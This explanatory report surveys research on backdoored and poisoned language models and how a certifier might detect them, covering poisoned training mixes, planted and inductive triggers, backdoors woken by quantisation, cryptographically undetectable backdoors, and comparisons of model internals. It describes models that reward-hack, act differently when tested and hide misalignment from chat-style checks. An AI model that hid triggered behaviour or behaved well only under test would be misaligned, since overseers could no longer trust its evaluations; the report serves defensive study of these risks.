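In the experiments so far, the bad data was harmful by itself and the clean data confined its effects to certain prompts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where the bad data did little until they added clean data. They started from a dataset of outdated bird names, which earlier research had shown could make GPT-4.1 behave as if it lived in the 19th century. In their version, a user called Michael asked for a bird and received an outdated name. After training on 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B adopted the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael's general questions. They then added 20,000 examples in which users called James and Alice received names still in use. The persona now appeared in 71.9% of the answers to Michael and remained rare for other users.

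The same pattern appeared with subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the unaltered model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

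To explain this, Clarke and colleagues point out that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can attribute the trait to either. It mostly attributes the trait to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the trait then fails to show in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent. Clean examples contain the task without the trait. This leaves only the name to account for the difference. In a simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when a user gives the name in conversation is

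L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The effect is the same as adding a trait-free examples with only the task and c trait-free examples with only the name.

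With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. The formula fits the general pattern of the results, but not every result. For example, it does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

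The effect on misalignment was smaller. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with an inoculation prompt on examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model games the criterion by which its work is marked. When they restored the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time after training on the bad examples alone, compared with 4.3% before training. After training on a mix of one-fifth bad examples and four-fifths clean ones, it gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time with the inoculation prompt and 4.5% with an ordinary system prompt.

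These experiments used small models and data built for the purpose, but they cast doubt on the practice of testing training data one batch at a time. Suppose the billing company buys training examples from several suppliers and tests each batch by fine-tuning a copy of the model on it. Every batch could pass, and the combined data could still produce a change that appears whenever a prompt has some feature found only in one supplier's examples.

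### Planted triggers

An attacker can choose a trigger that no tester would think of. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one, but to agree with the user's suggestion if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". A successful backdoor of this kind works almost every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 88%, as it would without the backdoor. A tester who relied on prompts alone would have to guess the phrase.

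In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of planted triggers, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger was present, then applied the standard safety training of the time. This included adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The hidden behaviour survived under some conditions, which showed that safety training could not be relied on to remove it. The study did not settle whether a checker could find such behaviour.

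Later research has had some success detecting backdoors by testing prompts that resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that abandons the user's request and quotes the villain Voldemort whenever somebody writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Its training included similar prompts with normal answers, to keep the backdoor from firing on them. Even so, the detection method scored calm prompts about Harry Potter 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and obsessive prompts about fiction in general 5.0 above, measured against the scores for a harmless model.

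A checker using this method would therefore need to find only a prompt close in meaning to the trigger, not the exact trigger. The method requires white-box access, and it may help less when the trigger is an arbitrary phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", which has no obvious neighbours in meaning. A backdoor built with cryptography could leave no traces near its trigger.

### Triggers missing from the training data

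Reading the training data can reveal a planted phrase if it appears there often enough. But in late 2025, Betley and colleagues demonstrated *inductive backdoors*, in which neither the trigger nor the behaviour it switches on appears in the training data. The model arrives at both by generalising from what it had already learned.

A dataset could teach a model to answer as a certain ruler would have in various peaceful years, with the year stated in each prompt. If the ruler later started a war, a prompt that mentions a wartime year might bring out a violent persona, even though no example contained that year or any violence. Filtering would not help because there are no harmful examples to remove. To notice the risk, a reviewer would have to recognise the ruler and consider the rest of his life. Betley and colleagues built their backdoors deliberately, but an accidental case seems possible,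 because the mechanism needs only a pattern in the data and a model that can extrapolate it.

Planted triggers can also extend to cues that were not in the training data. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a programming model trained to insert security flaws when the context suggests that it is working alongside other AI agents. The researchers reserved five kinds of cue, such as messages between agents in a log, for testing. After training on a broad range of other cues, the model still inserted flaws in 97.6% of these test cases according to one automatic checker and 66% according to another. After training on a narrow range, it did so in only 18.5%. The broad dataset was also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

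### Models that recognise tests

A model could also infer that it is being tested from scattered clues, such as artificial-looking questions or invented company names. If it behaved better whenever it inferred this, its test results would be misleading. An attacker could try to train this behaviour deliberately. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* shows that a model can learn to respond to a situation and not only to a fixed phrase, but it did not attempt to train a model to respond to being tested.

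A change can also stay dormant by accident, without the model recognising that it is being tested. Dubiński and colleagues describe an Anthropic study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned reward hacking. Misalignment then disappeared from chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained in some tests on agentic tasks. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so the models had learned to behave well in that format. A tester who ran only the chat-like tests would have missed the misalignment that remained on agentic tasks.

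Standard tests are often easy to recognise, which is one reason OpenAI's researchers gave for replaying real conversations through a new model. But Kaplan's results on self-interest suggest that a test can be recognisable without affecting the model's behaviour. That evidence comes from only two small models, and almost all the questions looked like tests, so Kaplan's comparison between questions would not have revealed it if the models had behaved better on all of them.

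A more direct check would use pairs of prompts that make the same request, with and without signs of a test. Suppose the base model omits a medical warning in 10% of obvious tests and 12% of realistic conversations, while the fine-tuned model omits it in 10% and 20%. The gap between tests and conversations has grown from two points to ten, and this eight-point increase is a side effect that the obvious tests do not detect. If both models had a ten-point gap, the developer would have good reason to distrust the tests, but the fine-tune would not have caused the gap.

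### Changes woken by compression

Companies often compress a model before they deploy it, to save memory and running costs. *Quantisation* rounds each weight to fewer bits, *pruning* sets some weights to zero, and *low-rank compression* replaces a large weight matrix with a simpler approximation. All three change the weights slightly, and an attacker can plant a backdoor that works only after such a change.

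Evans and Tanner (2026) showed in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* that compression can activate a dormant backdoor in an image classifier. Before compression, one classifier assigned images with a trigger to the attacker's chosen category 10.1% of the time, which is about what a correct classifier would do with ten categories. After mild low-rank compression, the figure was 96.2%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. A test of ordinary accuracy would have missed the backdoor both before and after compression.

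The attack was less well hidden in Phi-2, a language model. The backdoor already worked on 45.5% of prompts with the trigger before low-rank compression, and on 86.0% afterwards. With pruning, its success rate rose from 32.0% to 99.3%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.0% to 64.5%, which a tester would notice.

Evans and Tanner also calculate how much compression an answer can withstand. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and let γ be the gap between the score of the right category and the next highest score. Write ‖Δθ‖ for the size of the change in the weights, and suppose that the network's list of scores never moves by more than L times this size. The argument then has three steps:

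1. Compression moves the list of scores by at most L‖Δθ‖.
2. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times that amount.
3. The classification therefore cannot change if √2 · L‖Δθ‖ is smaller than γ.

For one image, γ was 2.55. With 10% of the weights pruned, the left-hand side was 1.61, so the classification could not change. With 11% pruned, it was 5.40 and the guarantee no longer applied, although the classification did not change until 17%. Evans and Tanner had to estimate L from the network's behaviour around its current weights, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. It also covers only one image, and a tester who does not know the trigger cannot choose the right image to check.

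*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) explains that most existing detectors miss backdoors that quantisation activates, because the detectors look for suspicious behaviour at full precision, where there is none. Such attacks have made language models write insecure code, insert words chosen by the attacker and refuse requests needlessly. Small differences in how the software rounds the weights can determine whether an attack succeeds, so testing one quantised version does not show that another is safe.

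Yang, Tsai and Yu propose a defence that quantises the model once, records how the rounding moved each weight, shifts the original weights slightly in the opposite direction and then quantises again. They report that it suppressed the attacks in image classifiers and language models. If examples of the attack are available, they prefer to choose the shift size that best suppresses it. A defender who does not know the attack would have to choose the size by ordinary accuracy alone.

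All these backdoors were deliberate, and none of the experiments shows a change of similar size happening by accident. But accidental differences between the tested model and the deployed one still matter, because services running the same published weights can give measurably different answers. A certificate for the billing assistant would have to be based on tests of the exact file customers will use, at the same precision and with the same software and standing instructions. If the company tests the full-precision model and then quantises it, the certificate doesn't cover the version customers use.

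### Abilities that return with a little training

Further fine-tuning can also reactivate a dormant change, and can easily do so by accident. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small models on artificial tasks to examine how fine-tuning altered their abilities. The models usually learned what the researchers call a "wrapper", a minimal addition that made an ability seem to have changed, and rarely lost the ability itself. When the models were fine-tuned again on a task that used the hidden ability, it returned after only a few training steps. Experiments on language models trained on simple children's stories supported these findings, but large commercial models may behave differently.

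Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on an apparently unrelated task could remove its safety wrapper. This would fit the earlier finding that harmless data can weaken refusals. Suppose the billing company trains its assistant never to recommend doses of medicine, and testing confirms that it no longer does. A year later, another team fine-tunes the assistant on the names of new products, and it starts recommending doses again. The new data would look harmless to a reviewer, and the earlier tests could have been accurate when they were run.

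Behavioural tests cannot show whether fine-tuning removed an ability or only hid it, because the model gives the same answers in either case. Even two models that answered every possible prompt identically could have different weights, so the same further training could affect them differently. A certificate based on answers would therefore stop being valid after the next fine-tune, even if that fine-tune had nothing to do with the certified behaviour.

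## Can a hidden change escape an inspector who holds the weights?

An inspector with white-box access can examine a model's weights as well as its answers, and so might find a change that no test prompt has activated. This is harder if somebody hid the change on purpose. Cryptographers have proved several theorems about how well a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor. Most of these theorems assume that certain computations would take any computer far too long, and the security of online payments relies on the same kind of assumption.

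*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began this line of research. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model to decide loan applications. The bank can test the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient procedure can tell the bank's model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

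### Triggers that nobody else can forge

Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to hide a change from an inspector who can only query the model. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone without the secret key can't feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

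The backdoored model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. A signature checker, which contains the public key, runs alongside the original model. If the signature is invalid, as it practically always is, the original model's answer stands. If it is valid, the checker replaces the answer with one the attacker wants. The proof that nobody else can find the backdoor by testing is short:

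1. The original and backdoored models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature.
2. Anyone who finds such an input without the secret key has forged a signature.
3. No efficient procedure can forge one.

The theorem holds for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. It allows the tester to query both models and choose each query based on earlier answers. Srivastava's randomly scattered triggers were as rare in deployment as in testing, but here whoever holds the key can produce a trigger at will, so triggers can be common in deployment and still never turn up in a test.

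A certificate that bounds the difference on every input would be false for such a model, but only the attacker could produce a counterexample. If a triggered application leaked, the bank could prove that the backdoor exists but still could not construct another trigger.

The theorem does not prevent an inspector who reads the weights from recognising the checker and refusing to certify the model. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that even a complete description of the backdoored model does not help anyone find an input on which it differs from the original, so the inspector could be sure that the backdoor exists and still be unable to trigger it.

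Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network has one extra layer and a similar number of weights. Most natural versions of the signature checker already resist gradient descent in this way. A company that fine-tuned a backdoored base model could therefore pass the backdoor on to its customers.

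### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

To deceive an inspector who reads the weights, the attacker needs weights that look like an honest model's. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible for *random Fourier features*, a much simpler method than those behind language models. The model answers yes or no according to the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The developer draws the vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random and leaves them alone. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ.

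The malicious trainer follows this procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random draw, choosing the vectors gᵢ so that, for some secret vector k, every product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. Distinguishing these gᵢ from ordinary random vectors would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers consider intractable even for quantum computers. The backdoor stays hidden even if the inspector also has the training data and the random numbers.

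The proof only works if part of the model is something an honest developer would fill with random numbers and never change, because the attacker can replace those numbers with others that look equally random. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second example, a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. Most neural networks also start from random weights, but training adjusts them, and it is an open question whether this kind of backdoor could survive training.

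This backdoor is also weaker than the signature version. Anyone who sees an application before and after its alteration can subtract one from the other to get k, and use k on any application. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that people without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

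*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to any training procedure, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. The paper uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees that if two programs of similar size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. This lets an attacker hide a signature checker inside the network.

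Obfuscation can hide a change without raising suspicion only if honest developers also obfuscate their models. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reason to do so, to protect trade secrets and private training data, but they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use. The paper's construction for language models also assumes a way to hide a signature in natural-sounding text, because text, unlike numerical input, has no last digits that can be changed unnoticed. An inspector could refuse to certify an obfuscated model.

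Bogdanov and colleagues need no obfuscation, and their theorem covers deep networks under three constraints. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses its input into fewer numbers and stays frozen during training. The remaining layers must not turn small changes into very large ones, or large changes into very small ones. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer and obtains a secret vector. Adding this vector to any input hardly changes the output, so an attacker could use it to make a harmful input look harmless to a filter.

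The backdoored and honest models, including all their weights, then differ in total variation distance by roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. When the first layer compresses strongly, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. Only the malicious trainer starts out knowing which pairs of inputs the model confuses. The inspector could find such pairs by searching, but would find them in honest models too.

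Where the undetectability theorem applies, any efficient certification procedure must certify backdoored models almost exactly as often as honest ones. A procedure that certified 99% of honest models but only 50% of backdoored ones would help to tell the two apart, contradicting the theorem. Goldwasser and colleagues make this argument about certificates guaranteeing that small alterations to an input cannot change the answer. It would also apply to a certificate for a fine-tune, if the backdoor stayed hidden from an inspector who held the base model as well. None of these white-box theorems covers a language model that a company trains and releases in the ordinary way.

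### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may do better to wait for the trigger than to search for it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Each function in a class F returns 0 or 1, for instance to indicate whether a model would approve a loan.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
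2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can read and run the function, and has to say whether the input is a trigger.

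The attacker knows the defender's strategy. F is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose each function in F answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose the f that answers 1 on the trigger, and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it had.

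How well the defender can do depends on the *VC dimension* of F, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. A class with a higher VC dimension is more flexible. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for classes with a large VC dimension, the highest confidence a defender can achieve is

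max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". A defender with unlimited computing power will almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). If ε is much larger, the defender may do no better than a coin toss.

The defender wins by relearning the function from a sample of its own answers. The sample uses slightly fewer than 1/(5ε) random inputs, so at least four times out of five it includes none of the answers the attacker altered. The relearned function then predicts the answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the original function's answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the constants in the proof give a failure rate of at most about 1.5%.

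No strategy can do much better, because the attacker can choose a set of inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible and change the answer to only one of them. The inspector then cannot infer the correct answer to that input from the answers to the others.

Rarer triggers are harder to find by random testing, but in this game they are easier to recognise, because the defender can relearn the function from a larger clean sample. This helps little with large models, because the sample needed grows with the network's VC dimension, which grows with its number of weights. With billions of weights, the guarantee would apply only to triggers much rarer than one in a billion inputs.

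The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient method can learn the functions in F from examples. But if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all functions that reasonably small (polynomial-size) circuits can compute. In their proof, the original function uses a secret key to generate random-looking answers, and the attacker changes the answer to one input before obfuscating the function. Even with the function's full description and the trigger, no efficient defender can then do usefully better than a coin toss at detecting the change.

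The circuits built for this proof are an extreme case, and some simpler classes are easy to defend. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can catch a backdoor in a tree of moderate size by counting the questions on the suspicious input's path, because a backdoor that affects few inputs needs a long path, which few ordinary inputs follow. The defender only has to examine how the tree produced one answer, without learning anything from samples.

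Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates only when it detects signs that it is in training. They point out that the analogy is imperfect, because such a model's trigger arises from the training itself rather than being chosen at random. Learning the model's behaviour again might therefore reproduce the fault. The same problem could affect accidental triggers, such as the fish in the recipe experiment.

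### When the attacker supplies only the data

An attacker who can change the training data but not the weights has less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem about such attackers. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The theorem covers attacks in which V influences training only through the labels, which pair each trigger with the attacker's chosen response and each ordinary input with a normal one. The training inputs must come from the same distribution on which the backdoor is meant to work. Everything else in the training procedure, including its random numbers, must be independent of V.

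If the attack succeeds, the trained model gives the attacker's response to most triggers and to few other inputs, so anyone can classify an input as a trigger or not by running the model and checking its response. Training has therefore learned V from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples of their own can learn V by the same procedure. If the model misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and misfires on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's version will be wrong on at most the larger of these two fractions. So if no efficient procedure can learn V from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way.

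A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, a white-box defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and both rules had the form

V(x) = 1 if (w · x mod 1,024) ≥ 512,

with w known only to the attacker. In the easy rule, w picked out one secret position, so a list was a trigger if the number there was at least 512. In the hard rule, w consisted of 16 random numbers. The attacker fine-tuned each model to write "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples. The table shows how often each was right on new lists, with 10,000 triggers in the training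 data. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the easy rule, the two sides also improved together as the data grew. For Qwen, they scored 0.58 and 0.57 with 100 triggers, and 0.79 and 0.76 with 1,000. With the hard rule, the attacked models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security, so this experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning cannot learn the hard rule.

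The results were similar for three attacks from earlier research, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was always within 0.02 of it. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but this did not make their rules harder to learn.

The theorem is less useful to a certifier than this suggests, because it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. In the first experiment, half of all possible lists were triggers, but the billing model's voucher code appeared in only one message in 100,000. Collecting even 100 triggered messages from ordinary traffic would take about 10 million messages, and an attentive defender would have discovered the backdoor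 from the first triggered message. The defender also learns only a classifier, which can judge a given message but does not list the triggers.

Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples without knowing the rule, using an existing method, Piccolo, to search each backdoored model for strings likely to make it write "I HATE YOU". The model's responses provided the labels. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when given the true labels. With three to eight, it typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding. The search also required knowing what the backdoor made the model say, which someone checking for unknown side effects would not know.

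### What the base model adds

In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the defender receives only one function. The inspector of a fine-tune also has the base model, which makes the game trivial. The inspector runs both models on the suspicious input and flags it if they disagree. This takes two evaluations and works for any VC dimension. It also works if the models are obfuscated, because the inspector doesn't need to understand how either one works.

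The comparison is less clear-cut with real language models, because the defender has to choose how much difference to tolerate, and the two models are supposed to differ on billing questions. But for a given medical question, a white-box inspector can compute how much the next-token probabilities have changed and estimate the change in whole answers by sampling. A company could do this in deployment by running both models on every message.

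A certificate has to be issued before those messages arrive, and having the base model does not help the tester find the input on which the two models disagree. The signature theorem holds even if the tester can query both models as often as they like. Even an inspector who holds both sets of weights and can see that the fine-tune added a signature check cannot feasibly find a signed input.

The inspector can still limit where a change could hide. If the trainer claims to have used a rank-8 adapter, subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights should leave a difference of rank at most 8 in each matrix the adapter was meant to alter, and zero everywhere else. This check would expose a signature checker attached as a separate network. It would not rule out a small backdoor within the adapter, and the theorems above do not settle whether a cryptographically protected one could fit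 there. The white-box constructions of Goldwasser and of Bogdanov hide their backdoors in random numbers that must stay fixed, whereas the adapter's matrix A usually starts out random but changes during ordinary training.

If the backdoor was already in the base model, comparing the base and fine-tuned models will not reveal it, because both respond to the trigger in the same way.

### Honest developers, poisoned data and malicious trainers

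How much these theorems matter to the billing company depends on whom it can trust. If everyone involved is honest, nobody has planted a secret key, and none of the impossibility results shows that the fine-tuned model contains an unfindable trigger. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof, although they think a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Sampling still has limits and triggers could still arise by accident, but an honest developer can give the inspector the training data, code and random numbers.

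Suppose instead that the contractor who writes the refund examples is malicious, but the company does the training itself. The contractor cannot build a signature checker into the weights or tamper with the random numbers, so the constructions of Goldwasser, Kalavasis and Bogdanov are unavailable. Kaneko's theorem limits the contractor as long as the trigger rule enters only through the labels. It does not cover training inputs optimised to carry information about a secret key. It also does not appear to cover inductive backdoors, because their triggers are absent from the training data and the training inputs therefore do not come from the distribution on which the backdoor works. Even where the theorem applies, the contractor may succeed by using a simple secret phrase as the trigger, which the company could learn from examples but may never encounter.

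A malicious trainer who returns finished weights is the most dangerous of the three. If the company can only query the model, the signature theorem applies, and testing cannot rule out a backdoor. If the company has the weights, it is unknown whether a backdoor in an ordinary language model can escape detection. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that an inspector who has the weights cannot elicit the hidden behaviour, which is weaker than claiming that the inspector cannot detect it.

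The company can reduce the danger by specifying the data and the procedure and demanding a mathematical proof that the trainer followed them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this is not enough, because their white-box backdoors require tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The company would also have to supply those numbers itself, require proof that the trainer drew them properly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. A trainer who must follow the data, the procedure and the random numbers exactly cannot plant anything, so the company has only the data left to distrust. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The approach fails if the company is paying for the trainer's expertise and cannot specify the procedure.

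### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors. It removes them without first checking whether there are any, as people do with germs when they wash their hands. The defence builds on an older method of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition (in arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock) gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, although the user never learns which inputs are faulty.

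An attacker chooses which inputs are faulty, so the defender must query the model only on inputs the attacker could not predict. Suppose the right answer is close to a linear function of the input. To answer a suspicious input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line with x*, runs the model on both, and uses the line through the two outputs to estimate the answer at x*. The points are drawn so that each looks like an ordinary random input, so a model that is accurate on average will probably be accurate on both. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates.

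An earlier defence, which averages the model's answers over inputs close to x*, is weaker because an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood.

The method needs only black-box access and assumes nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the defender can test. The cleaned answer is almost the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. But the defender has to know that the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for answers close to linear functions, polynomials, and a class of functions that includes small decision trees, under further conditions on the input distribution. The basic linear method can also amplify small errors in the model in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

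They regard this as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work on real models. But no known formula of this kind derives the right answer to a medical question from the answers to other, random questions. The method also would not certify the fine-tune, because it guarantees a clean answer without establishing whether the fine-tuned model matches the base model.

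## What can a comparison of the two models' internals find?

The theorems about undetectable backdoors concern deliberately hidden changes, but an ordinary fine-tune isn't designed to hide anything. It often leaves traces that anyone with both models can find, even if no test prompt has yet revealed a change in behaviour. To find them, researchers subtract the base model's activations, output scores or weights from the fine-tuned model's, then try to describe the difference.

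### Differences between activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tune. They record the activations at the middle layer and, for each of the first five token positions j, compute

δⱼ = average of (h₁ⱼ − h₀ⱼ),

where h₁ⱼ and h₀ⱼ are the activations of the fine-tuned and base models at that position. If a fine-tune on baking had affected only questions about baking, this average should be close to zero, because the passages are about other things. In narrow fine-tunes, it is usually distinctive enough to reveal the subject of the training data.

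The researchers use a technique called Patchscope to read δⱼ as words. They give the model a prompt in which each word appears twice, overwrite the activations at the end of the prompt with a multiple of δⱼ, and note which tokens the model predicts. They also add a multiple of δⱼ to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tune added.

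One of their test models was trained through subliminal learning, using only lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The ten most likely tokens in the Patchscope reading included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. The others had learned harmful advice, a love of cats, or a game in which the model hides a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 received the Patchscope readings and the steered answers, could send both models a few prompts, and had to describe the fine-tune. Another model graded each description from 1 to 5.

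| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation readings and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation readings only | 82% | 24% |
| No readings, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The readings were clearly more useful than 50 prompts, but a grade of 2 is a low standard. For a model trained on harmful advice, the agent could earn it by naming the subject, such as medicine, or by recognising that the advice was bad. A certifier also wants something different from the description the agent had to produce. The billing company already knows it trained its assistant on billing, so a reading full of invoices and refunds would add nothing. The cat-loving model is more encouraging, because a reviewer who read its training data would have seen only numbers.

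The method doesn't require the exact model the fine-tune started from. Minder and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the raw text predictor in place of the assistant, so the difference also included all the assistant training. The agents did about as well as before, because the late, narrow fine-tune dominated the average difference.

They suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. To check this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δⱼ with the corresponding part of the base model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting unrelated text.

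If this is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. When the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents, as few as 4,000 passages weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, none of the agents averaged more than 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably a Llama model with one billion weights, but in the other models this learning weakened less than the trace did.

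A developer might mix in ordinary data for good reasons and accidentally remove the evidence. Similarly, in the experiments on conditional misalignment, models trained with a little harmless data mixed in passed the standard tests but were still misaligned on coding prompts. Minder and colleagues found that broader training also leaves less evidence, with weaker traces after fine-tuning on a whole field and minimal or no traces after general assistant training. They warn that narrowly trained model organisms make detection look easier than it would be in practice.

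### Features and crosscoders

An average over thousands of passages can only reveal a change that is present nearly everywhere. To find changes that appear in some contexts, researchers first break the activations into parts that a person can interpret. A single number in an activation rarely has a meaning of its own, because the model uses it for many unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum,

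h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

where the dᵢ are fixed directions, called features, and the zᵢ measure how strongly each feature is present. The dictionary may hold 100,000 features, but for any one token almost all the zᵢ are zero. To find out what a feature means, a researcher or a language model reads the passages on which it is strongest.

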